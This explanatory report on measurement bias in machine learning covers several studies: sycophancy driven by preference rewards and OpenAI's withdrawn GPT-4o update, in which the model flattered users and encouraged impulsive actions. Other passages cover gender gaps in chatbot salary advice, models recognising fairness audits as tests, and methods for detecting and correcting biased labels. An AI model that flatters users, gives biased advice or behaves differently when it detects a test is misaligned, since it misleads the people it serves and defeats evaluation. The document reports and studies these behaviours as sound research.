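The first column should be zero for all five models, because each had already preferred the right answer. The older model lost many correct answers even when the user suggested them, so any change to the question seems to have disturbed its scores. The AllenAI model deferred to users most clearly, almost always siding with those who were right and usually with those who were wrong.

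Fein and colleagues did not train language models on these rewards, so their tests don't show how much of each bias would reach a chatbot. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) did train language models this way in *From Constitutions to Control*, using a bias they had deliberately added. They asked small language models to recommend one of two occupations, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men, to people whose descriptions differed only in name and pronouns. They then switched some of the preference labels that went against the stereotype so that they favoured it. Language models trained with ordinary reward models gave more stereotyped job recommendations as the share of switched labels rose. They also gave more stereotyped film recommendations, although the training had covered only jobs.

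Some developers replace human raters with a language model that follows written principles, but this may not remove the problem. Gaebler and colleagues had Google's Gemma 3 rank answers using the principles that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, which explicitly discourage sycophancy. They then fitted a reward that was a weighted sum of scores for many behaviours, and the weight on sycophancy was positive. When two other models ranked the answers, the weight was near zero for one and negative for the other, so the result depends on the rating model.

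### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

A well-known failure of this kind happened in ChatGPT in April 2025, when 500 million people were using it each week, by OpenAI's count. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o, which finished rolling out on 25 April, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

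OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. According to the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company wrote that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses.

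A thumbs-up to a model's answer has much the same weaknesses as a like on social media. It records how the user felt when they read the answer, before they found out whether the advice was good. A user who is told that their plan to quit their job is brave may give a thumbs-up immediately, and will rarely come back months later to change it.

OpenAI released the update after its standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. But the company judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the trial had much the same bias as the new training signal. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company overruled them because of the positive signals from users. It later called this "the wrong call" and said it would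 let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

OpenAI's account does not show how much of the increase in sycophancy came from the thumbs data. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, and OpenAI did not report a test that removed only the new signal. The company also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases.

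### Women's ages online and in ChatGPT's résumés

Text and pictures can contain errors before anyone rates an answer, but these errors are usually hard to prove because there is no independent record of what the text should say. Age is an exception because census data provide such a record. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) compared the apparent ages of men and women online with their ages in the US census.

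The researchers analysed nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. Some came with the subjects' true ages, and people or software estimated the rest. Women were younger than men in every collection, although the census shows no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce. Among celebrities on IMDb, whose real ages are known, the gap was 6.5 years.

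For ordinary occupations, the team matched 867 job categories in Google Images to industries in the census. In sales, women were older than men in every census year examined, but in Google's pictures the men were older. The same was true in production and service work. The census does not publish ages by gender for individual occupations, so the team could compare only whole industries.

The pattern extends to text. The researchers measured how strongly GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, associated each of 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" or "chairman of the board", with men and with older age. The two associations had a correlation of 0.87, and eight other language models showed similar patterns.

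Guilbeault and colleagues tested whether a chatbot would reproduce the pattern. In June 2024, they had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, half for women's names and half for men's. On average, the women were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 years less relevant experience. ChatGPT then scored the quality of the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and each extra year of age added about 0.04 points more to a man's score than to a woman's.

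That difference is small, at about 1.2 points over 30 years. Young women also scored higher than young men, so the scores did not simply favour men. ChatGPT had written the résumés it scored, and they differed in more than the name. The experiment therefore doesn't show how it would score two résumés that differed only in the name.

The images also affect people's beliefs. In an experiment, 459 Americans estimated the average age of people in various occupations after searching Google for pictures of either those occupations or unrelated things. Compared with participants who had searched for unrelated things, those who had picked an image of a woman in the occupation guessed 1.75 years lower, and those who had picked an image of a man guessed 0.64 years higher. People who absorb such beliefs may repeat them in text that later models learn from.

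### Salary advice

More recent studies test whether models' advice changes when users' requests differ only in a name or a stated attribute. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked four models to advise candidates who were about to negotiate a job offer. The candidates had the same qualifications, experience and occupation, and the prompt signalled gender only through first names and pronouns. Each model answered 20,000 times, recommending a target salary and a range, then ranking 25 things the candidate could negotiate for, such as flexible hours or shares in the company.

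All four models recommended higher salaries for men. The average gap ranged from $1,594 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in between. The models also advised men to negotiate within a wider range.

The models also ranked benefits differently for women and men. The odds that a model ranked remote or hybrid work as more important were 2.3 times as high for women as for men, and the figure for parental leave was similar. The models ranked shares, relocation assistance and severance pay higher for men. In a separate experiment with open-ended questions, 80% of the mentions of childcare support were in advice to women. The prompts contained no information about whether a candidate had children.

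Users would find this hard to notice because each piece of advice is reasonable in itself, and a woman who gets it doesn't see what the model would have told a man. But the finding may not hold for every way of asking. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) studied older models and signalled identity through markers in the user's own writing. The models recommended lower salaries for non-White applicants than for White ones, but higher salaries for women than for men.

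### Hiring, lending and medical decisions

When models act as the employer instead of the candidate's adviser, recent tests mostly find no disadvantage for women or minorities. Gao and colleagues' paired-résumé study found a reversal after GPT-3.5-turbo, with ten of 12 later models significantly favouring women, by up to 5.8 percentage points. GPT-5.4-mini favoured neither men nor women and neither Black nor White names. But it recommended lower salaries for women in the negotiation study, so a model that shows no bias in a hiring test can still give unequal advice about pay.

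*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) is the most recent test of this kind. It tested five models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, on job applications, credit files and emergency patients, using names that signalled different races and genders. The models rated cases one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Shortlisting rates for Black and White job applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points. Being first on the list helped a candidate at least as much as any demographic signal did. The study could have missed small biases, because its least sensitive comparisons could detect only differences above about a fifth of a standard deviation.

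Pain treatment is a demanding test because good evidence shows that American doctors undertreat pain in minority patients, and models learn partly from what doctors write. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave written cases to 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and several open models, presenting each case under eight identities that combined four races and two sexes. In the main study, none of 1,386 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction, and the models' pain ratings were equivalent across groups to within one point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioids were less precise. A smaller study of four of the models could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

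Other attributes may have larger effects than race and sex. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an experiment by Omar and colleagues in which nine models assessed 1,000 emergency cases. Each case had 32 versions with the same clinical details but different social labels. The models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for others. They also recommended advanced scans significantly more often for patients with high incomes. Young and Matthews cite a later study in which homelessness, substance use and psychiatric history changed patients' priority in harmful ways, but race, language and insurance did not.

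Models may also favour groups that people have tended to disadvantage. In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, Gillani and Baig (2026) had seven models, mostly small ones, choose between five fictitious doctors whose ratings, fees and names varied at random. A female name raised a doctor's chance of selection by 2.5 percentage points, and Black, Hispanic and South Asian names raised it by 1.3 to 2.9 points compared with White names. A better patient rating raised it by 31 points. But the models almost never mentioned gender or ethnicity in their reasons, so a patient who asked for an explanation would not have learned of the preference.

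### Which gaps come from biased measurement?

As with Amazon's hiring tool, a gap alone doesn't show that the training data were wrong. The gap could also come from data that accurately record an unequal world, from the developer's later choices, or from a difference that ought to affect the advice.

The evidence for measurement bias is strongest in the study of ages, because its results can be compared with the census. Online pictures will mislead someone who uses them to learn how old saleswomen are. But the source of the error varies. The celebrity photographs give correct ages, and women on IMDb may be younger because film studios prefer to cast young women. If so, the age gap would accurately reflect unfair casting in the film industry, and it would become measurement bias when a model applied it to accountants. The census also cannot confirm that ChatGPT's figures for work experience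 were wrong, although women who are 1.6 years younger would be expected to have less experience.

Salary advice is harder to classify because women earn less than men on average, so a lower target might reflect accurate pay data. But for the same candidates, the gap between the targets for men and women differs by a factor of ten across the four models, so they can't all match real pay. Born and colleagues also consider whether the models had correctly learned that women tend to care more about flexibility. They asked 500 Americans which job terms suited a breadwinner and which a caregiver, and these ratings closely tracked the models' rankings. The advice therefore matches a stereotype, but testing whether it also matches what women want would require comparing it with real candidates' preferences.

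Even accurate averages would be a poor basis for the advice. A candidate wants to know what a particular employer might pay, and women's average pay is a weak proxy for that. The advice could also contribute to the pay gap it reflects, since people who expect less in a negotiation tend to get less. Born and colleagues did not study how users respond, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The reversed findings suggest that training after the initial training on text changed the models' preferences. Human employers in field experiments have favoured White names, and models trained only on text might be expected to do the same. GPT-2 and GPT-3, which predate most of this later training, recommended different pain treatment for different groups, and newer models mostly don't. Gao and colleagues think that developers' efforts to remove bias first overshot and then came closer to neutral. This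 fits the history of OpenAI's models, which favoured White names in 2023, Black names in 2024 and neither in 2026. But nobody outside the companies has compared the same model before and after each stage of training, and the preference could have come from raters, written principles or changes in the text.

Some differences in medical advice are correct. A doctor should consider pregnancy when a young woman has abdominal pain, for instance, so a model that ignored sex entirely would make mistakes. The sixfold difference in mental health referrals is much harder to defend, because the clinical details were identical and, according to the published summary, neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported it. The difference is probably an error, though the experiment can't show whether the error came from the text or the ratings.

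Finding no gap doesn't show that the training data were sound, either, because later training may have suppressed a bias only in situations that resemble a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models identical applications under different names, then asked what the request had been for. The models' answers described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Hiding the comparison among applications of varying quality cut this to 2%, and the models still showed no significant bias, which makes that result more convincing than most.

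A model can also give every group of patients the same wrong advice. In the pain study, the share of responses that gave the same White male patient the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model and its settings. Most of these models treated the groups alike, but they could not all have been right about the dose.

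## How measurement bias is detected

Developers normally check a model by holding back part of the data during training and comparing the model's predictions with the labels in that part. This detects a model that has merely memorised its training cases, but not one that has learned a systematic fault in the labels, because the held-back labels have the same fault.

Fairness checks that use those labels can fail in the same way. Suppose a model gives the same risk score to patients from two groups, but 20% of those in group A and 30% of those in group B have a disease. If doctors diagnose 90% of the cases in group A but only 60% in group B, the records will show the disease in 18% of these patients in each group. The scores will look equally well calibrated for both groups, even though the patients in group B are 1.5 times as likely to have the disease.

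### When a test names the wrong group

A test against biased labels can even get the direction of the bias wrong. Li and colleagues showed this with data from the 1994 US census, in which the label was whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. About a third of the men did, but only a tenth of the women. That label is fine for predicting income, but an employer might use it as a proxy for the pay people deserve for their skills. To simulate labels for deserved pay, the researchers randomly switched some women's labels from "no" to "yes" until women had the same share of "yes" labels as men.

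In one study, models were trained on the original labels with a method that picks new training cases partly to reduce gaps between groups. When tested against those labels, the models were more accurate for women than for men, and the gap narrowed as the method collected more data. When tested against simulated values of the construct the labels were meant to measure, they were less accurate for women, and the gap widened.

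The labels used to test a model can change which group seems to get better predictions. A model that answers "no" for every woman is 90% accurate for women if a tenth of them are labeled "yes" in one test, but only 67% accurate if a third are labeled "yes" in another. If the model is 80% accurate for men, whose labels are the same in both tests, women seem to get better predictions than men in the first test and worse predictions in the second.

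Li and colleagues found the same reversal in a set of 1,471 tweets labelled for offensive language. Models seemed more accurate on tweets in African American English when tested against biased labels, and less accurate when tested against reference labels. The researchers deliberately created a worst case by giving each tweet the label of whichever annotator was most biased against the dialect. The reference labels may also be flawed, because they come from one of the tweet collections in which Sap and colleagues found a link between dialect and labels. The experiments show that testing can lead researchers to misidentify which group a model is less accurate for, but not how often this happens.

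An auditor cannot tell from the census data alone which of the two tests is right, because a label is biased only relative to the construct it is meant to measure. To detect label bias, the auditor needs something from outside the dataset, such as an argument about what the label means, a second measurement, or knowledge of how the records were produced.

### Checking what a label measures

Social scientists dealt with measurement bias long before machine learning, and Jacobs and Wallach adapted their checks for algorithms. The checks test for reliability, which means that repeated measurements agree as long as the construct hasn't changed, and construct validity, which means that the measurements capture the intended construct. Construct validity has seven parts, which *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, also lists.

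One of their examples is the "value-added" model, which many American school districts use to measure teachers' effectiveness from changes in pupils' test scores. The table applies each check to these models and includes two cases that Jacobs and Wallach take from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. The entries for discriminant, predictive and consequential validity illustrate what a district could look for and are not findings.

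| Check | Question | Value-added scores |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Do repeated measurements agree? | A respected teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next |
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Test results are related to teaching, but a 90-point jump in a year is hard to believe |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Test results miss much of what teachers do, and the model assumes that the effects of past and present teachers simply add up |
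| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other sound measures? | A teacher with excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents got a low score |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up some other construct? | Scores might follow pupils' family income |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related outcomes that it doesn't include? | Pupils of high-scoring teachers should do better later in ways the tests don't cover |
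| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers have good reason to believe about the construct? | Scores this unstable are unlikely to |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Teachers might neglect whatever the tests leave out |

Several of these checks need no new data, so a developer can apply them before training a model. For instance, asking whether medical spending depends on anything besides illness would have raised the problem of access to care. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) applies the same framework to language models used to grade other models' answers.

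However, the checks have no fixed threshold for passing, and Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is always a matter of degree. Two cases suggest a problem with value-added scores but don't show how many teachers are affected. Reliability is also weak evidence that a measure is free of systematic error. If a health system underspends on the same patients every year, its spending figures will be consistent but still a poor measure of need.

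Agreement between measures can mislead too. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Jacobs and Wallach point out that its scores would probably agree with those of other tools based on arrests, and that this agreement would falsely reassure people about all of them.

### Comparing scores with a second outcome

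The most convincing evidence of measurement bias usually comes from a second, better measure of the construct. The hospital study compared risk scores with patients' illnesses, and the tax study used random audits to learn what taxpayers really owed. Only a sample of cases needs the second measure, but the sample has to include people whom earlier decisions would have left out.

The second measure may have its own errors, and it is not obvious which of them would invalidate the comparison. In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) use the order of cause and effect to determine this. They compare groups by sufficiency, a criterion that holds when people with the same score have the same average outcome regardless of group.

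Let Y be the construct, Y' the proxy and A the group. Sometimes the construct causes the proxy, as when a disease leads to a diagnosis. The proxy is then unbiased if people with the same true value have the same chance of each recorded value, whatever their group:

Pr(Y'|Y, A) = Pr(Y'|Y).

In other cases the proxy comes first, as when a doctor uses high blood pressure as a proxy for future heart disease. It is then unbiased if people with the same blood pressure have the same risk of heart disease, whatever their group:

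Pr(Y|Y', A) = Pr(Y|Y').

An auditor can look for a real difference between groups by using a second proxy that has the same error rates in both. Consider the patients with equal scores from the start of this section, of whom 20% in group A and 30% in group B are ill. Diagnosis is a biased proxy for illness because doctors miss more cases in group B. Suppose researchers also give everyone a blood test that misses 30% of cases in both groups and gives no false alarms. It will find the disease in 14% of group A and 21% of group B. The test understates the gap, but it couldn't have produced one if the groups had been equally ill. A gap in the results of such a test is therefore good evidence of a real gap. The absence of a gap is weaker evidence that the groups are equally ill, because a noisy enough test could hide a difference.

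The inference reverses when the proxy comes before the outcome, as blood pressure comes before heart disease. If blood pressure is an unbiased proxy and has the same distribution in both groups among patients with the same score, their risk of heart disease must also be the same. But a difference in blood pressure doesn't prove a difference in risk, because it might lie in a range that hardly affects the heart. Both conclusions assume that the features affect the later variable only through the earlier one.

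Mhasawade and colleagues checked this reasoning with simulated data in which they knew the construct's true values. A model trained on a biased proxy met the sufficiency criterion when they tested it against that proxy, but failed it when they tested against the construct or unbiased proxies. The failure was easier to see with a less noisy proxy.

They then used the synthetic version of the hospital's data again, treating spending as a biased proxy for health and the number of chronic illnesses as an unbiased one. They trained a model to predict spending without race. At a given score, White patients cost more than Black patients, so a developer who trusted spending as a measure of health might have concluded that the model was unfair to White patients. Adding race to the model removed the difference in spending at the threshold for referral to a doctor, but it widened the difference in illness,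 so Black patients had to be even sicker than before to get the same score.

The approach's main weakness is that it needs at least one unbiased proxy, which a researcher has to identify using knowledge of the subject. Mhasawade and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can identify a biased proxy without an unbiased one. Even in the hospital example, the count of illnesses depends partly on what doctors diagnosed. If they missed more illnesses in Black patients, the true gap in health was larger than the measured one.

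### Testing whether a model predicts the wrong thing

A developer with no trustworthy second measure may still know what the model should not be predicting. For instance, an admissions model should predict academic success better than it predicts applicants' race. Coston's *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (January 2026) turns this idea into a statistical test.

The developer chooses one or more acceptable outcomes, such as grades, and an unacceptable one, such as race. The test starts from the assumption that the model has the flaw. If L is the model's error on an outcome, then with one acceptable outcome the hypothesis to reject is

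E[L(unacceptable)] ≤ E[L(acceptable)].

The procedure has three steps:

1. Using data set aside for the purpose, convert the model's scores into probabilities separately for each outcome. This measures how much the scores reveal about race, even though the model never set out to predict it.
2. Calculate the error for each person and each outcome. With log loss, the error is −ln(p), where p is the probability given to what turned out to be true.
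3. Check whether the errors on the unacceptable outcome are larger than chance would explain. With several acceptable outcomes, rank the errors within each person, average the rank of the unacceptable outcome, and compare the result with what random reshuffling produces.

If the errors on the unacceptable outcome are significantly larger, the model passes. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the model may be flawed or the sample may be too small.

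Coston tried the test on law students, using a simple model that took admission test scores and college grades and predicted whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7% of students and the best-predicted for only 2.4%. It did not pass for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students. A second model, trained to hide race, did not pass either.

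The result for race is weaker evidence than it looks. Since 93% of the students were White, giving every student a 93% chance of being White yields an average log loss of only 0.25, with no information about individual students. About half the students had above-median grades, so giving each a 50% chance of this yields a loss of 0.69. Coston converts the scores separately for each outcome to allow for such differences, but race still has the advantage of a lower starting loss. A model that assigned random scores would also have failed the test for race.

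AUC is more informative here because it doesn't depend on how common an outcome is. The first model's AUC was 0.89 for race, compared with 0.63 for first-year grades, the outcome it was trained on. This is reason for concern, although the scores could be related to race without the model relying on it. For the model trained to hide race, the correlation between scores and race fell from 0.39 to 0.10, so its failure to pass may be due more to a weakness in the test than to a problem with the model.

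Coston also tested COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with re-arrest within two years as the acceptable outcome. The scores did not pass the test for either being under 25 or being Black, though the result for race missed narrowly, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. The AUCs were similar, at 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black.

Even a clear pass would have shown only that the scores followed re-arrest more closely than race. As Coston acknowledges, it would not have answered the main question of whether re-arrest was a fair measure of reoffending. The test is best at catching a model that has mostly learned the wrong thing. It could easily miss one that predicts a plausible but biased label, as the hospital's software did.

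### Changing a single attribute

Unlike most other methods, correspondence tests don't use outcome labels, so a faulty label cannot distort the result. An auditor needs only access to the model and a way to change the signals of race, gender or another attribute without changing anything else.

A gap in the outputs shows that the model responds to the attribute, but it doesn't show why, since omitted variables can produce the same gap as biased labels. To find out whether the labels are biased, an auditor has to combine the test with another method, such as checking the labels against an independent record.

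The test can also miss severe measurement bias. The hospital's software would have passed, because changing a patient's recorded race would not have affected the score.

### When the audit has measurement errors of its own

Most of these methods compare groups, so the auditor has to know which group each person belongs to, and often nobody has recorded this. American lenders generally may not collect data on applicants' race except for mortgages, so regulators have inferred it from names and addresses, as in a 2013 case against Ally Bank over car loans. Regulators have also considered similar methods for testing insurers, in draft rules in Colorado and guidance in New York.

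*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) examines how using inferred race affects audit results. The researchers used records of 1.85 million voters in 100 ZIP codes in North Carolina, where voters state their own race. They matched each voter with the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of that age and gender in that ZIP code. They then inferred race from first name, surname and address, using the same kind of Bayesian calculation as the tax study, and assigned each voter to the most likely group.

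The method put about a third of Black voters in the White group. Of the voters it assigned to the Black group, 74% had described themselves as Black and 22% as White. Each inferred group was therefore a mixture, and its average premium was a mixture as well:

average for an inferred group = sum of (share of each true group in it × that group's average).

Based on self-reported race, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than White voters. If that were the only difference, errors in inferring race would put the inferred Black group's average $2.08 above the true White average and the inferred White group's average $0.37 above it. The measured gap would then be $1.71.

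| Group | Gap with White voters, self-reported race | Gap expected from mixing alone | Gap measured with inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

The measured gap for Black voters was larger than the true one because the errors were not random. The method tends to assign people to the predominant group in their area, even when they belong to another, and premiums were higher in heavily Black areas. The inferred Black group therefore contained too many people from ZIP codes with high premiums. After the researchers controlled for age, gender and local income, poverty and unemployment, the measured gap was still too large, at $2.27 instead of $1.74. For Asian and Hispanic voters, the estimates with these controls were nearly right.

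This dataset probably exaggerates the problem, since drivers of the same age and gender in a ZIP code all have the same premium. Errors linked to location matter less when prices also depend on a person's own driving and credit history. But an auditor who has only inferred data on race can't tell whether a measured gap is too large or too small, even if most of the inferences are correct.

One response is to report a range instead of a single figure, as the tax study did, and to check the assumptions behind the range on people whose race is known. Another is to get better data. Xin and colleagues point to a British government proposal for trusted third parties to hold demographic information and make the comparisons, so that insurers never see that information.

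### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act will make some of this checking compulsory. Article 10, as adopted in 2024, covers the data that providers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems. Providers must document where the data came from, how they collected, labelled and cleaned it, and why any personal data was originally collected. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose.

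Providers must also examine the data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Under the article, these duties apply especially to systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, as in predictive policing.

A less prominent requirement in Article 10 of the EU AI Act is the most relevant to measurement bias. Providers must state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. A hospital's spending records could be complete and free of errors but still be a poor measure of patients' need for care, and a check of accuracy alone would miss this. A provider that had to write down "spending measures need" would at least have to defend the claim. But Article 10 doesn't prescribe a particular test or say how much bias is acceptable.

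European data protection law restricts the use of information about race and health, which can make it difficult to check for bias. The EU AI Act as adopted allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such information when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus have extended the legal basis for some of this use, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

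Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the same amendments to 27 July 2026. They postponed the start of the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems with listed purposes, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Ordinary social media feeds are not on the list. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to publish technical standards on how to comply.

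## How measurement bias is corrected

Every correction relies on either a better measurement from outside the dataset or an assumption about how the errors arose, because developers can't tell from the dataset alone how far its labels depart from the quantity they are meant to measure. Developers can apply a correction to the data, the training method, the features or the model's outputs.

### Better labels and more labels

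The most direct remedy is to measure the construct itself. If a better measure is already in the records, as the hospital's data on illness were, the developer only has to use it as the label. Otherwise someone has to collect it, which may be affordable only for a sample. Adriaensen and colleagues give an example using celebrity photographs, where the original annotators had often mislabelled whether a person's mouth was slightly open. Other researchers later corrected the labels. A model trained on the corrected labels scored 10% higher on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, than the same model trained on the originals.

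Collecting more labels of the same kind may not correct the bias. In the census experiment described earlier, Li and colleagues compared five ways of choosing which people to label next. One of them, adaptive sampling, checks which group the model is currently less accurate for and collects more examples from that group. This is sensible if the labels are right, but the biased labels made the model appear less accurate for men when it was actually less accurate for women, so the method could collect more examples from the wrong group.

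The researchers started with ten labelled people and then added as many as 200 more. The true gap widened similarly with all five methods of choosing whom to add, including random choice, so the choice of people can't be the whole explanation. Presumably the model was also learning the biased labels more exactly. A developer who compared several models on such labels could pick the most biased one.

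*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) compared underrepresentation with label bias by removing members of a disadvantaged group from the training data and, separately, switching some of the group's positive labels to negative. Wrong labels reduced fairness considerably more than missing people did, and even a small share of wrong labels had a sizeable effect. A developer with a limited budget should probably check some existing labels before paying for new ones.

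### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often the labels are wrong, simple algebra can undo the error. As before, let α be the share of true negatives recorded as positive and β the share of true positives recorded as negative. Rearranging the earlier equation for a yes/no label gives

Pr(Y = 1|X) = (Pr(Y' = 1|X) − α) / (1 − α − β).

Suppose doctors wrongly diagnose a disease in 5% of healthy people, and miss 15% of cases in group A and 35% in group B. A model trained on diagnoses gives a patient from each group a risk of 29%. The corrected risks are

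group A: (0.29 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.15) = 0.24 / 0.80 = 30%

group B: (0.29 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.35) = 0.24 / 0.60 = 40%.

The developer can also build the correction into training. A training algorithm normally charges a penalty for each prediction, L₁ if the answer is yes and L₀ if it is no. The corrected penalties are

for a recorded yes: ((1 − α) × L₁ − β × L₀) / (1 − α − β)

for a recorded no: ((1 − β) × L₀ − α × L₁) / (1 − α − β).

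In group B, a recorded yes then counts as 1.58 ill patients minus 0.58 healthy ones, and a recorded no as 1.08 healthy patients minus 0.08 ill ones. These weights give the correct totals on average, though they look odd for any single patient. Of 100 group B patients with a true risk of 40%, the records will show the disease in 29. The corrected number of ill patients is 29 × 1.58 − 71 × 0.08, which equals 40 when the weights are not rounded.

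*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) presents two corrections of this kind for labels whose error rates differ between groups. One needs the rates in advance, and the other relaxes that requirement. Both assume that the rates are the same for everyone in a group, which is often false. For example, police in Memphis made arrests for a much smaller share of assaults than police around Nashville did, so a single rate for Black offenders in Tennessee would be wrong in both places.

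The corrected risk also depends heavily on β. If the developer wrongly believed that doctors missed half the cases in group B, the corrected risk would be 53% instead of 40%. Smaller errors had less effect in a simulation by Adriaensen and colleagues, who gave labels a bias probability of 30% and corrected them using a range of assumed values. The model was most accurate when the assumed value was right and lost little accuracy when it was slightly off.

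A model cannot learn the error rates from the biased data alone during training, because too many combinations of error rates and true risks fit the data equally well. A recorded risk of 29% could mean a true risk of 30% with few missed cases or 40% with many. Adriaensen and colleagues instead estimate the error rates from a small subset that has both biased and correct labels.

Guerdan and colleagues show that two suitable facts are enough. If some patients definitely don't have the disease, the share of them with a diagnosis gives α. If some definitely have it, perhaps because of a biopsy, the share without a diagnosis gives β. The true overall rate of the disease can replace either fact. For instance, if α is 5%, surveys find that 20% of a group are ill, and the records show 17%, then

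0.17 = (1 − β) × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80,

so β is 35%.

### Correcting for treatment as well

Error rates may also depend on what someone did about the case. Medical spending, for instance, had different error rates as a label for patients inside and outside the hospital's care programme. Treatment can change the true outcome too, and the people who got it usually differ from those who didn't. Guerdan and colleagues correct for all three problems together, using a separate part of the data for each step:

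1. Estimate α and β separately for treated and untreated people.
2. Estimate each person's chance of treatment from their features.
3. To predict what happens without treatment, train a model on untreated people with the corrected penalties, giving more weight to those who had been likely to get treatment.

The weights in the third step work like the ones that correct clicks for unequal display. The researchers tested the method on simulated data in which they knew every true outcome. The table shows how often each model, trained on 60,000 cases, correctly predicted the outcome without treatment.

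| Model | 40% of positives missed, no false positives | 20% of positives missed, 20% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores label errors and treatment | 54% | 55% |
| Has perfect labels but ignores treatment | 62% | 60% |
| Accounts for treatment but ignores label errors | 51% | 75% |
| Joint correction, error rates estimated | 69% | 67% |
| Joint correction, error rates known | 74% | 73% |
| Trained on the true outcomes without treatment | 77% | 77% |

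Ignoring label errors did little harm when false positives and false negatives were equally common. Such errors pull every probability towards 50% but never across it, so yes/no predictions stay the same. When 40% of positives were recorded as negatives, a case needed a true risk of 83% for its recorded risk to reach 50%, and the model that ignored label errors did badly.

The joint correction was the most reliable method, but its score dropped several points when the error rates had to be estimated. In the second column, it did worse with estimated rates than a model that ignored label errors. A developer with only rough estimates should therefore test whether the correction helps.

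Guerdan and colleagues also used data from two randomised trials, one of public health insurance in Oregon and one of job training, and deliberately switched some of the labels. When the error rates were known, their estimates of the programmes' effects were about as good as those from correct labels. Weighting for past treatment did not visibly improve these estimates. The method assumes that the data include every reason for treatment that also affects the outcome, and that every kind of person had some chance of receiving each decision. Neither assumption is safe if, for example, a social worker acted on something a caller said by phone.

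### Modelling how the records came about

Sometimes a developer knows roughly why the records are wrong but has no error rate for each kind of person. Mikhaeil and colleagues propose Bayesian measurement models for such cases. These treat the construct as an unobserved quantity and describe how it produces the proxy. For diabetes, they give each person an unobserved severity u, which depends on the person's features. The person has diabetes if u is above 0, but gets a diagnosis only if

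u > t + e,

where t is higher for people without health insurance and e is a small allowance for individual differences, such as reluctance to see a doctor.

The diagnoses alone aren't enough to determine t, because a population with little diabetes and good access to doctors could produce the same records as one with more diabetes and poor access. The researchers therefore chose t using the outside estimates of undiagnosed diabetes mentioned earlier. The model's predictions closely matched actual rates of diabetes in both groups and were better than those of ordinary regressions with or without insurance status. Including insurance status made the ordinary regression worse, but it was useful in the model that represented its effect on diagnosis.

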